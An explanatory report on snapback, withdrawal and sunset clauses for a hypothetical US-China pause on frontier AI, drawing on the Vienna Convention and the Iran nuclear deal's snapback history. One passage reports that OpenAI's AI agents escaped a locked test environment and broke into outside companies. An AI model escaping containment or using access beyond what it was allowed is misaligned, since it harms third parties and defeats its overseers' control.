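# Snapback, Withdrawal and Sunset Clauses in a Reciprocal AI Pause

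## What a reciprocal AI pause is and how it can end

A reciprocal AI pause is an agreement under which each participant stops or limits its development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) on condition that the others do the same. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, but researchers have drafted versions of one, and the heads of the largest AI companies now publicly argue for milder forms of the idea. Most of this work concerns what a pause would forbid and how inspectors would check compliance. Governments will want to know how a pause ends before they sign anything, but that question has had little attention, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper on the subject.

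Reciprocity matters because a country that pauses alone achieves little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. A government that paused alone with so short a lead would lose it in less than a year, and the technology would still be developed. It will therefore pause only if its rival does, and it needs to know how quickly it may restart if the rival cheats or leaves, or if a third party overtakes them both.

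### An example agreement

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 the United States and China sign a five-year agreement. Each promises that nobody on its territory will train an AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Each declares its large data centres and admits the other's inspectors. A third state, with a good laboratory and several thousand AI chips, declines to sign.

The United States and China are the parties to this pause. The third state is a holdout, meaning that it can develop advanced AI and remains free to do so. Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which contains the general rules for agreements between states, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Companies can also be parties or holdouts in designs where laboratories make the promise themselves.

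The limit on operations is a compute cap. The figure of 10^24 comes from the MIRI draft, a model treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to postpone superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. The cap is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train, so neither party would be allowed to repeat a training run completed two years earlier.

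AI progress can continue under a cap of this kind because developers can still get more out of each operation through better data and algorithms, as Finke notes. The MIRI draft therefore restricts some research as well. The parties also keep their chips installed and their pre-2027 models running, so either government could be training above the cap soon after deciding to, whereas a state that has dismantled its missiles has to rebuild them first.

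Some proposals would enforce the promise by having the two governments hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that either could halt the other's development. Finke assumes the less favourable case, in which nobody has such a switch and a violator mainly suffers damage to its reputation. The same assumption applies in the example. The other detailed design for a US-China deal is Plan A, a slowdown agreement that the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposed in "AI 2040" in July 2026.

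### Five ways it can end

The first possibility is a response to a breach. For example, American inspectors might find an undeclared data centre in China with a training run under way at ten times the cap, and Washington might then claim release, meaning freedom from its own restraint. The outcome would depend on who decides whether the breach happened and how long they take. Russia made a similar claim about New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, when it suspended its participation and alleged that the United States was not complying.

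A party can also withdraw lawfully, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. If its government concludes that the pause no longer serves the country, it can give notice, and its obligations end when the notice period does. Most arms control treaties allow this if the withdrawing state explains which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

Suppose a third state, outside the pause, acquires enough chips to train at the cap and starts building data centers for them. Neither party has cheated, and both still want to monitor each other, but they now face a competitor under no limit. Governments have handled this kind of problem through the ordinary withdrawal clause. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush cited the risk of future missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states, though the treaty bound only Washington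 and Moscow. Ending an AI pause this way would be a waste, since the parties might both prefer to raise their limits together and keep inspections in place.

The five years run out on 1 January 2032. Expiry requires no accusation or stated reasons, and everyone can see it coming. This predictability is also a weakness. Finke warns that developers who are confident the parties will not renew can use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of development.

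The remaining way for a pause to end is the one the parties presumably hoped for, in which they agree that they have dealt with enough of the danger and lift the cap. Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the limit when it is met, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. With a compute cap the difference is one of degree, because the parties can raise the limit in steps, and a high enough limit amounts to no agreement. Finke reviewed eight cases, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their drafters had mainly provided for a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

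These endings overlap, so a drafter has to write each clause with the others in mind. If Washington suspected a hidden Chinese training run but had only satellite pictures and an informant as evidence, it could allege a breach and try to prove it, give notice of withdrawal without proving anything, or, in the fourth year, wait for the pause to expire. If withdrawal takes three months and a finding of breach takes twelve, a government in a hurry will withdraw rather than use the breach procedure. If withdrawal takes longer than a finding of breach, a party that wants to leave for ordinary reasons has a motive to allege a violation.

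### What happens when the treaty is silent

If the two governments agree on the cap and the inspections but set no terms for leaving, general treaty law governs how either can withdraw. China is a party to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States signed the convention and never ratified it, but treats many of its rules as binding custom, so lawyers on both sides would begin from the same articles.

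Article 54 lets a state leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. A treaty with no end date does not expire, so if it also has no withdrawal provision, a state can leave only by consent. In a treaty of two parties, that gives each government a veto over the other's departure. This is tolerable for agreed relaxation, where both want the cap lifted. It works badly as soon as their interests diverge, because a party that benefits from the other's restraint can withhold consent long after the danger has passed.

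Under Article 56, a government may not withdraw on its own from a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties demonstrably intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Washington's lawyers would argue that a pause is temporary by nature, and that arms control treaties routinely let a state leave when its supreme interests are at stake. Beijing's would reply that the negotiators knew the standard clause from the NPT, the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and still left it out. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court seems unlikely to settle the matter in time. Even a government that won would have to give at least twelve months' notice, which is longer than the entire American lead on Finke's figure.

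Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, looks more promising for the case of the holdout. It is a narrow rule, framed as a prohibition with an exception. A state may not rely on changed circumstances to end or leave a treaty unless:

- the change is fundamental and the parties did not foresee it;
- the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent;
- the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations they still have to perform.

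Finke suggests that a likely case would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the signatories. That seems optimistic, because anybody drafting a pause today foresees a holdout catching up. Finke does, and so do Scher and colleagues, who expect that a US-China agreement without global enforcement would lose its effect within a couple of years for this reason. The third condition is also a problem. When the third state in the example finishes its data centre, the American obligation becomes more dangerous to keep, but it is still to train nothing above 10^24 operations.

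The parties could add a preamble declaring that they consent only because no outsider is close to the frontier. The preamble would be good evidence that this was an essential basis of their consent, but it would also prove that they had foreseen the change. They could instead write a clause that provides for the change.

A better case under Article 62 might be an unexpected discovery, such as a training method that needs a thousandth of the chips and makes the cap meaningless overnight. Even then, the state would have to invoke the article promptly, because under Article 45 it loses the right to do so if it learns the facts and then, by its conduct, acquiesces in the treaty's continuing. A government that watched a rival's progress for a year without acting might lose that right.

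Leaving out a withdrawal clause also makes exit all or nothing. Under Article 44, a state must withdraw from the whole treaty unless the parties agree otherwise. In the example, the United States could not lift its cap while keeping its inspectors in Chinese data centres, although both governments would probably want that arrangement during a dangerous few months. Article 60 provides a fuller default rule for breaches, but it has difficulties of its own.

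A pause agreement could omit an exit clause, as the United Nations Charter does, but including one seems better where no party can switch off another's chips. The argument for omitting it is that if leaving takes everyone's consent, the pause ends only when everyone believes it is safe to end it. This appeals to people who hold that nobody should ever build certain kinds of AI. Finke rates the option as middling for tracking the real level of risk and low for preserving sovereignty, and adds that a state with too little flexibility is more likely to violate the agreement. A government that wants to leave and has no lawful way to do so can still break the pause, and the easiest way is to start training without telling anyone. A lawful exit would at least let the other side know when that government is leaving.

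A withdrawal clause does not by itself prevent disputes. North Korea invoked the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003, and many governments still do not accept that it has left the treaty.

### The position in December 2026

The idea of a pause conditional on others pausing now has support from inside the AI industry. Anthropic published a report called "When AI builds itself" on 4 June 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls it a significant report on the pace of the AI race. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic argued that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. In Anthropic's view, a useful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together, under the same conditions and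 with effective verification. This would be a reciprocal pause among companies, and the Fudan commentary infers that both the United States and China would have to take part.

The following month employees of the leading laboratories took up part of the argument. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later said that the industry may have to pace development so that society has time to adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported his remark alongside the problem that no laboratory wants to slow down first. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed a week after the disclosure and soon had over 1,200 signatures, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan,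 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed, and they disagreed about what should follow. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since recommended that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

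Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and has gone further, though not as far as a pause. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He warned that compliance would be hard to verify. Pacing here means taking adequate time over safety, not halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

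Amodei now wants Congress to require, among other things, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. None of these measures is reciprocal in the sense used here. A statute would bind American companies whatever Chinese laboratories did, so every Chinese laboratory would be a holdout from the first day. On the same Monday, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a relaxation clause. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the two argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

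Governments have moved much less. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But days later Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (Al Jazeera, reposted as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, left them to police themselves. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

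David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's legislation "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and firms with many small custom models cannot. This argument has some force against audits and risk assessments but less against a bare compute cap, which small models stay under. However, the MIRI draft would also require approval for runs a hundred times smaller than its ceiling. Other critics asked why an industry should petition Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists that complaint alongside naivety about China, and grants that all the criticisms have merit. Anthropic's answer to the question of why companies don't stop by themselves, given in June, is that a laboratory stopping alone changes little.

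Trump's objection is more fundamental, because he objects to reciprocity itself. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the downsides of their own proposal, but accept it because they think the race is worse. A president who disagrees will want to know how much of the lead would survive a failed pause, which depends largely on how quickly the United States could lawfully resume.

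## Writing a snapback clause on the model of the Iran deal

A government that wants to be able to resume paused work quickly could ask for a snapback clause. Such a clause automatically restores an earlier legal position after a complaint of breach unless a vote stops it, so the complaining government needs neither a court ruling nor a majority. The best-known example is in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Governments have tried to use it twice. The United States tried in 2020 and failed, and Britain, France and Germany succeeded in 2025, although Russia and China still deny that they did.

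Iran made the deal with those six countries and the European Union. It accepted close inspection and limits on its nuclear programme, some of which would end in stages. In return the others lifted sanctions, including those in six resolutions that the UN Security Council had passed between 2006 and 2010. Once the Council had ended its sanctions, restoring them would ordinarily take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The negotiators' solution is partly in the deal and partly in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal and has its text attached. The UN Security Council (2015) record of the meeting shows that all fifteen members, including Russia and China, voted for the resolution. They also declared that the deal should set no precedent for other states, but that need not stop anyone from using it as a model for an AI pause.

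### The procedure, day by day

Suppose France believes that Iran has exceeded a limit. Under paragraph 36 of the deal, France can refer the issue to the Joint Commission, a committee of the participants, which has 15 days to resolve it. Any participant can then refer the issue to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days. France or Iran can also request an Advisory Board, either alongside the ministers' review or instead of it. France and Iran each appoint one member, and the third is independent. The Board gives a non-binding opinion within 15 days, which the Joint Commission then considers for no more than five days. If France is still dissatisfied and deems the issue "significant non-performance", it may stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both.

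Under paragraph 11 of the resolution, the Council must vote within 30 days of the notification on a draft that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member submits such a draft within ten days, the Council's president must submit one. Under paragraph 12, the old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, unless the Council adopts the draft or decides otherwise.

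| Stage | Days allowed | Running total | Who can prolong or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | 15 | 15 | The participants can extend it by consensus |
| Foreign ministers, Advisory Board or both | 15 | 30 | The participants can extend the ministers' time by consensus |
| Joint Commission considers the Board's opinion | 5 | 35 | Nobody can extend it |
| Security Council | 30 | 65 | The complaining state can report that the issue is resolved; the Council can vote to continue relief |

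Under the Iran deal, a complaint that goes through every stage without an extension takes 65 days. But the deal doesn't limit the number or length of extensions, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) pointed out.

Paragraph 13 lets the complaining state stop the snapback by telling the Council, before the 30 days are up, that the issue has been resolved. This gives the parties a final month to negotiate, and sanctions return automatically if the talks fail. Another provision protects companies that signed lawful contracts with Iran during the sanctions relief by not applying the restored sanctions to those contracts retroactively.

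No independent body has to find that Iran broke the deal. It is enough for France to believe that it did and say so. The British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, relied on this in 2025 when she told the Council that the clause required only a notification, according to Mishra in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*.

### How the question reverses the veto

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). Under this ordinary procedure, if France proposed restoring the sanctions on Iran and Russia voted no, the sanctions would stay lifted.

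Under Resolution 2231, the Security Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief. If a permanent member such as France votes no, the draft fails and the sanctions return, even if Russia votes yes. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, report that some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". Ordinarily, sanctions pass only if all five permanent members vote for them or abstain. The drafters kept each member's vote the same but changed the question put to the vote, so that disagreement among the permanent members restores sanctions instead of blocking them.

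Sievers and Daws also noted that the draft fails if too few members vote for it, so the ten elected members matter too. An abstention counts against the accused because it withholds a vote the draft needs, even though members usually abstain to stay out of a dispute.

The same procedure was of little use to Iran. It could refer a complaint to the Joint Commission like any other party. But if it then notified the Security Council, the members would vote on whether to continue Iran's own sanctions relief, so a successful complaint would bring the sanctions back on Iran. Its only practical remedy was to stop carrying out its side of the deal. The negotiators knew this, since paragraph 26 includes Iran's warning that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to do so.

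### The American exit and the attempt of 2020

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and began a campaign of "maximum pressure" on Iran's economy. No clause in the deal prevented the withdrawal or penalized it. Iran kept to its limits for about a year, then began to exceed them, which was its only remedy. In January 2020 it lifted its last operational restrictions on enrichment. Britain, France and Germany referred Iran to the Joint Commission on 14 January, and the participants extended the 15-day period twice, the second time indefinitely, according to the timeline in Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*.

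That same month John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, argued that the United States could trigger the snapback itself. The Europeans disagreed because paragraph 11 reserves that right to a "JCPOA participant State", and in their view a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant. But the wording of paragraph 10 supported the American position, since it lists the United States by name as a participant and the resolution has no rule for removing a name from that list.

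The United States tried to trigger snapback later in 2020, and most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister and an interested party, gave the following account in a 2025 letter that Iran International published. The Council's president wrote on 25 August 2020 that the Council was not in a position to act. Thirteen of the fifteen members wrote on 21 September that the American notification was invalid. The Secretary-General and his staff then declined to restore the sanctions, citing the divisions among the members.

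It would have been odd if a government could leave a deal, impose its own sanctions and then invoke the deal's penalties against a party that had stayed in. Still, the outcome depended on the meaning of one noun, which the drafters could have defined in a line. The episode also showed that even an automatic clause needs somebody to decide whether a valid notification has arrived, and the resolution gave nobody that job.

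### The European notification of 2025

By the summer of 2025 Britain, France and Germany had held the right to trigger snapback for almost ten years without using it, and Iran had been outside the deal's limits for most of that time. In June Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. On 28 August the three European governments notified the Security Council.

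The three governments were running out of time. The deal had taken effect on 18 October 2015, as the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Deal Takes Effect* records, and paragraph 8 of the resolution ended all its provisions ten years later, including the right to restore the sanctions. Paragraph 9 made an exception only for sanctions that had already returned. Sanctions could return only 30 days after a notification, so the last workable date to notify was about 17 September. If the governments had started a fresh complaint and every earlier stage had taken its full time, they would have had to begin by about 13 August.

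The expiry date also shaped the bargaining. The Europeans offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium, according to Davenport (2025), *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to restart cooperation. The Europeans thought the agreement insufficient because it set no timetable for access to the bombed sites. Araghchi said that he and the French had made progress on a compromise, but that France could not get American approval for it.

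South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put the required draft resolution to continue sanctions relief to a vote on 19 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions. No veto was needed to defeat the draft, because it fell five votes short of the nine required. But if the Council had instead voted on whether to restore the sanctions, Russia and China could have vetoed the proposal.

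On 26 September the two countries proposed extending the resolution for six months, to 18 April 2026, and lost by the same vote. Slovenia objected that an extension should come with precisely defined conditions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, when it was still the evening of 27 September in New York.

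The fixed expiry date gave Iran a reason to hold out until 18 October, and gave the Europeans a reason to act while an inspection arrangement was less than three weeks old. If they waited past that date, they would permanently lose the right to restore UN sanctions, but using it would take away most of their remaining leverage. A later expiry might not have saved the deal, which had already collapsed by then.

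### The dispute over whether it worked

Russia, China and Iran say that the notification was void, that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025, and that the sanctions have ended permanently. *UN Sanctions on Iran*, an analysis by Sedehi, a doctoral student in international law at Oxford, divides their case into arguments about procedure, good faith and what lawyers call clean hands.

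The procedural argument is the strongest. Under paragraph 37 of the deal, the complaining state should describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the earlier stages of the dispute procedure. The Europeans had opened that procedure in 2020, but according to Sedehi the Joint Commission never met on the complaint, and nobody took the later steps. The Europeans had also made the same argument against Iran, saying it could not cut back its commitments in response to the American exit without first exhausting the procedure.

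Their reply relies on the text of the resolution. Paragraph 11 mentions only a notification and a 30-day period. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" the participants to use the deal's own procedures, while paragraph 11 sets out what the Council "decides". The indefinite extension of 2020 also required consensus, so Iran presumably agreed to leave the complaint unfinished.

On good faith, Iran cites the Cairo arrangement and its talks with France, and the Europeans answer that Iran did not meet the conditions they had set. The clean-hands argument is that a state which breaks an agreement cannot claim rights under it. Russia, China and Iran say the three European governments went along with American sanctions and added restrictions of their own, so Iran never received the trade it bargained for. The International Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to dismiss a claim on clean-hands grounds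 at the preliminary stage, but has left open whether the argument might count when it decides the merits. Sedehi thinks the complaint would be stronger as an appeal to reciprocity and good faith.

The Europeans seem to have the better case on the deal's wording. But the deal provides no judge who could bind Russia and China, and its Advisory Board could only have offered an opinion. Russia's ambassador told the Council that snapback had not happened and would not happen, and his government has acted accordingly.

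### Enforcement and inspections through 2026

The return of the old resolutions revived the committee that oversees the sanctions. All Council members sit on it, and it works by consensus, so a proposal passes if no member objects within ten days. Even adopting an agenda requires consensus. Russia and China, which regard the committee as illegitimate, have therefore been able to keep it from doing anything. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that by August 2026 the Council had gone a record eight months without agreeing who would lead its committees that year. Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that Russia and China again rejected the committee's legitimacy in September.

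The panel of experts that should have investigated violations never started work, and the members Secretary-General António Guterres proposed were never approved. The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, and the United States proposed extending it by a year. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reported that Russia and China vetoed the proposal on 17 September, with eleven members voting in favour and two abstaining.

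In 2015 the drafters reversed the effect of a veto for one decision, so that a veto would restore the sanctions rather than block their return. Every later decision came under the ordinary rules, which let Russia or China veto it. Sievers and Daws identified part of this problem in January 2020, when they noted that Resolution 2231 does not explicitly address which body would manage restored sanctions.

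The sanctions have some value because they freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals, penalise missile development and give governments that accept them a legal basis for enforcement. Eight delegations, including Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, called on all countries to enforce them in June, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). But Sedehi expects many states to use the legal dispute as a reason to hold back, and nobody can make Russia or China comply. The United States has since pressed for a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

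Inspections have gone worse. Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement when the sanctions returned, though it stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. On the day of an IAEA board vote in September, Iran said routine inspections were "materially impracticable" while it was under attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the move as largely symbolic, since Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

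*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by 19 November inspectors had not seen the bombed sites for almost a year and a half, and in the previous quarter had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran can account for its last known stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% needed for weapons.

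Most of this had causes other than the snapback. Iran had exceeded the deal's limits years earlier, and the air strikes did more than any resolution to end inspections. The clause worked as designed, restoring six resolutions on schedule despite the opposition of two permanent members. Those resolutions even prohibit all enrichment, though Iran regards them as void. But the clause could not restore the limits and inspections that Iran had accepted in exchange for sanctions relief.

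### Choices for an AI pause

Snapback in the Iran deal would restore penalties, but the same clause in a reciprocal AI pause would restore the freedom to train. If Washington complained about a hidden Chinese training run and the clause took effect, China's only penalty would be that American laboratories could exceed the cap again. A pause could also include stronger penalties. For example, if the United States had relaxed its controls on chip exports to China as part of the bargain, those controls could return automatically.

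The choice of default matters most, and the Iranian model doesn't transfer well to two parties. In the example from 2027, the United States and China are the only parties, so any vote on a disputed breach would end one to one. If the pause continues after a tie, the accused can block every complaint. If a tie releases the accuser, either government can leave whenever it likes by alleging a breach and waiting, so the snapback becomes a withdrawal clause in practice. Sending the question to the Security Council would not help, since either country could veto a resolution to continue the pause.

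The parties need a third voter, which could be a standing panel of technical experts appointed when they sign. The cap would stop binding the accuser after a set number of days unless the panel found that no breach had occurred. This puts the burden on the accused government, which seems right because it controls the data centre and can let inspectors in. If the cap instead bound the accuser until the panel confirmed a breach, the accused would gain from every day of delay. But under the first arrangement, a false complaint would succeed if the panel deadlocked. An odd number of members and a minimum standard of evidence for filing would reduce that risk but not remove it.

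The clause should define "party", because in 2020 the United States claimed it could still trigger snapback after leaving the Iran deal. A state could lose the right to complain on the day it gives notice of withdrawal, since that date can't be disputed. It is harder to decide whether a party that is itself in breach may complain. A clean-hands rule, which would bar it from complaining, seems fair but should apply only after the panel has found a breach. If an accusation were enough, each government would hurry to accuse the other first. The clock should start automatically when a complaint is received, so that no presiding official can stall it as the Security Council's president did in 2020. The panel can rule on any objection while the clock runs.

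An agreement among more than two parties also has to settle how many of them must complain to trigger the snapback. Any single state in the Iran deal could trigger it, including Germany, which has no permanent seat on the UN Security Council. If any one of twenty governments could end an AI pause for everybody, the pause would last only until the most nervous government lost confidence in it. The parties could instead require complaints from two or three governments before the whole agreement lapses.

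The remedy has to be worth something to every party that can complain, as Iran's experience in 2018 shows. If China accepted the cap in exchange for chips and the United States then stopped the shipments, a clause that could only restore American export controls would give China nothing, so a Chinese complaint would have to free China from the cap.

The Iran deal's 65 days look slow for AI. Suppose the undeclared data centre has 10,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^25 operations, ten times the cap, would take about 29 days, so the violator would finish training before the first 35 days of dispute stages were over. The full 65 days is almost a third of the seven-month American lead that Finke estimates. But a very short deadline is also dangerous, because the panel needs time to tell a forbidden run from a permitted one, and a mistake ends the pause.

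One compromise is to require the accused to stop the suspected run and admit inspectors within, say, five days. A refusal would release the accuser at once. If the accused cooperates, the panel can take another month without anyone gaining an advantage. The parties should allow only one extension, of fixed length, after which the complaint counts as having completed its stages. Otherwise a complaint could stall like the European one of 2020, which lay unfinished for more than five years and was then used as an argument against those who had filed it.

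An AI pause could avoid the rush to trigger snapback that came before the Iran deal's October 2025 deadline by providing that any complaint filed before expiry runs to its end. This matters if the clause carries penalties as well as release from the pause. Without such a provision, a complaint filed in December 2031 under a 65-day procedure would lapse with the agreement, so each side would have to file by late October or give up its leverage. Resolution 2231 had this defect because the sanctions had to be back in force before the final date. If a complaint leads only to release, expiry takes nothing from the accuser, since everyone is free on 1 January 2032 anyway.

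The last choice is who must carry out the result. An AI pause has an advantage over the Iran deal here, because a government can release itself from the pause without help. The United States could start a training run without a committee or cooperation from Russia or China. But a chip embargo works only if the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment take part, and they may dispute the finding as Russia and China did. Those countries should commit to the embargo in advance, in a text they sign. The technical panel and the inspectors also need members, money and a mandate that last as long as the pause, so that the accused country never votes on whether they continue.

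## Deciding what a breach allows the other parties to do

If a technical panel finds that China trained a model above the cap, the agreement still has to specify whether the snapback penalizes China, releases the United States from its own obligations, or both.

A penalty falls mainly on the violator, and governments can adjust its size or lift it if the finding turns out to be wrong. But it does nothing to recover the ground the other parties lost while they kept to the cap. A government that expects to have a decisive technology in six months might put up with sanctions until then. Releasing the other parties from the cap lets them catch up. But it also frees the violator, which no longer has to hide its data centre, and restarts the race that the governments signed the agreement to avoid.

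### Why release is a doubtful threat

A government that uses its release from the pause hurts itself. Scher and colleagues regard a race to superintelligence as one that everybody loses. If the US government agrees, then after a Chinese breach it can either keep American laboratories idle while China trains, or join a race that it believes may kill everyone. It might well keep them idle, and China can anticipate this when deciding whether to cheat.

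The threat to resume training after a breach is more convincing from a government that fears falling behind more than it fears the race. Such a government would certainly follow through, but it is also the one most likely to be looking for a reason to leave. If the only consequence of a breach is that the other parties are released from the pause, most of the deterrence therefore comes from the party that values the pause least.

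Slantchev's lecture notes *Game Theory* (2004) use a repeated prisoner's dilemma to derive a standard result on when permanent retaliation keeps two rivals cooperating. In each period, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player that defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. In a pause, cooperating means keeping to the cap, and one period is the time a violator can train before the other side is training too.

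Call the payoff from cheating alone T (temptation), the payoff from a working pause R (reward) and the payoff from a race P (punishment). The discount factor δ measures how much a government values the next period compared with this one, so at 0.9 a gain next period is worth 90% of the same gain now. Keeping to the cap for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping to the cap is at least as good when

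δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 1/2. If the temptation rises to 10, the threshold rises to 8/9. If instead the payoff from a race falls to −1, the threshold falls to 1/4, because a worse race is a stronger deterrent. But at −1 the victim would do better by staying idle and getting 0, so it has no reason to carry out its threat to race. The formula works only if the other side believes that retaliation will follow.

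Ordinary impatience is unlikely to undermine cooperation. A government that values next year at 80% of this year has a discount factor of about 0.94 over 100 days, well above one half. But the result requires an open-ended game, since Slantchev shows that cooperation unravels when the players know which round is the last. A pause with a fixed end date needs a separate solution to that problem.

A more serious difficulty is that the game may not continue after the cheating. A violator might use its time alone to build a system that nobody can catch up with or resist. It would then collect 3 in every period for ever, against 2 for cooperating, and no amount of patience would make the pause worth keeping. If w is the chance that a defection is decisive in this way, the condition becomes

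δ(1 − w) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the original payoffs and a δ of 0.94, cooperation fails once w exceeds about 47%. If permanent dominance is worth 10 a period instead of 3, that threshold falls to about 10%. A government that expects superintelligence to destroy whoever builds it would not be tempted to break the pause, but each side needs to know that the other believes this too.

### How long a head start the violator gets

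The chance of a decisive defection depends on the head start, which is how long the violator develops before the other parties resume. It is the total time taken to detect the breach, decide on a response and restart development. If these steps take 60, 30 and 10 days, the head start is 100 days. The table compares this with some alternatives and shows how much training the hidden data centre of 10,000 chips from the earlier example could do in each case.

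| Case | Detection | Decision | Restart | Head start | Training done, in multiples of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 days | 35 |
| Faster decision | 60 | 10 | 10 | 80 days | 28 |
| Faster detection | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 days | 24 |
| Decision as slow as the Iran deal's | 60 | 65 | 10 | 135 days | 47 |

Cutting the decision from 30 days to 10 shortens the violator's head start by only 20 days. Even an instant decision and restart would leave a head start of 60 days, long enough for the violator to finish two runs at ten times the cap, so detection matters most in this example. The 60 days would apply mainly to hidden sites, because the MIRI draft requires continuous monitoring at declared ones. The draft relies on national intelligence agencies and insiders to find hidden sites, and the parties would have to offer those insiders asylum.

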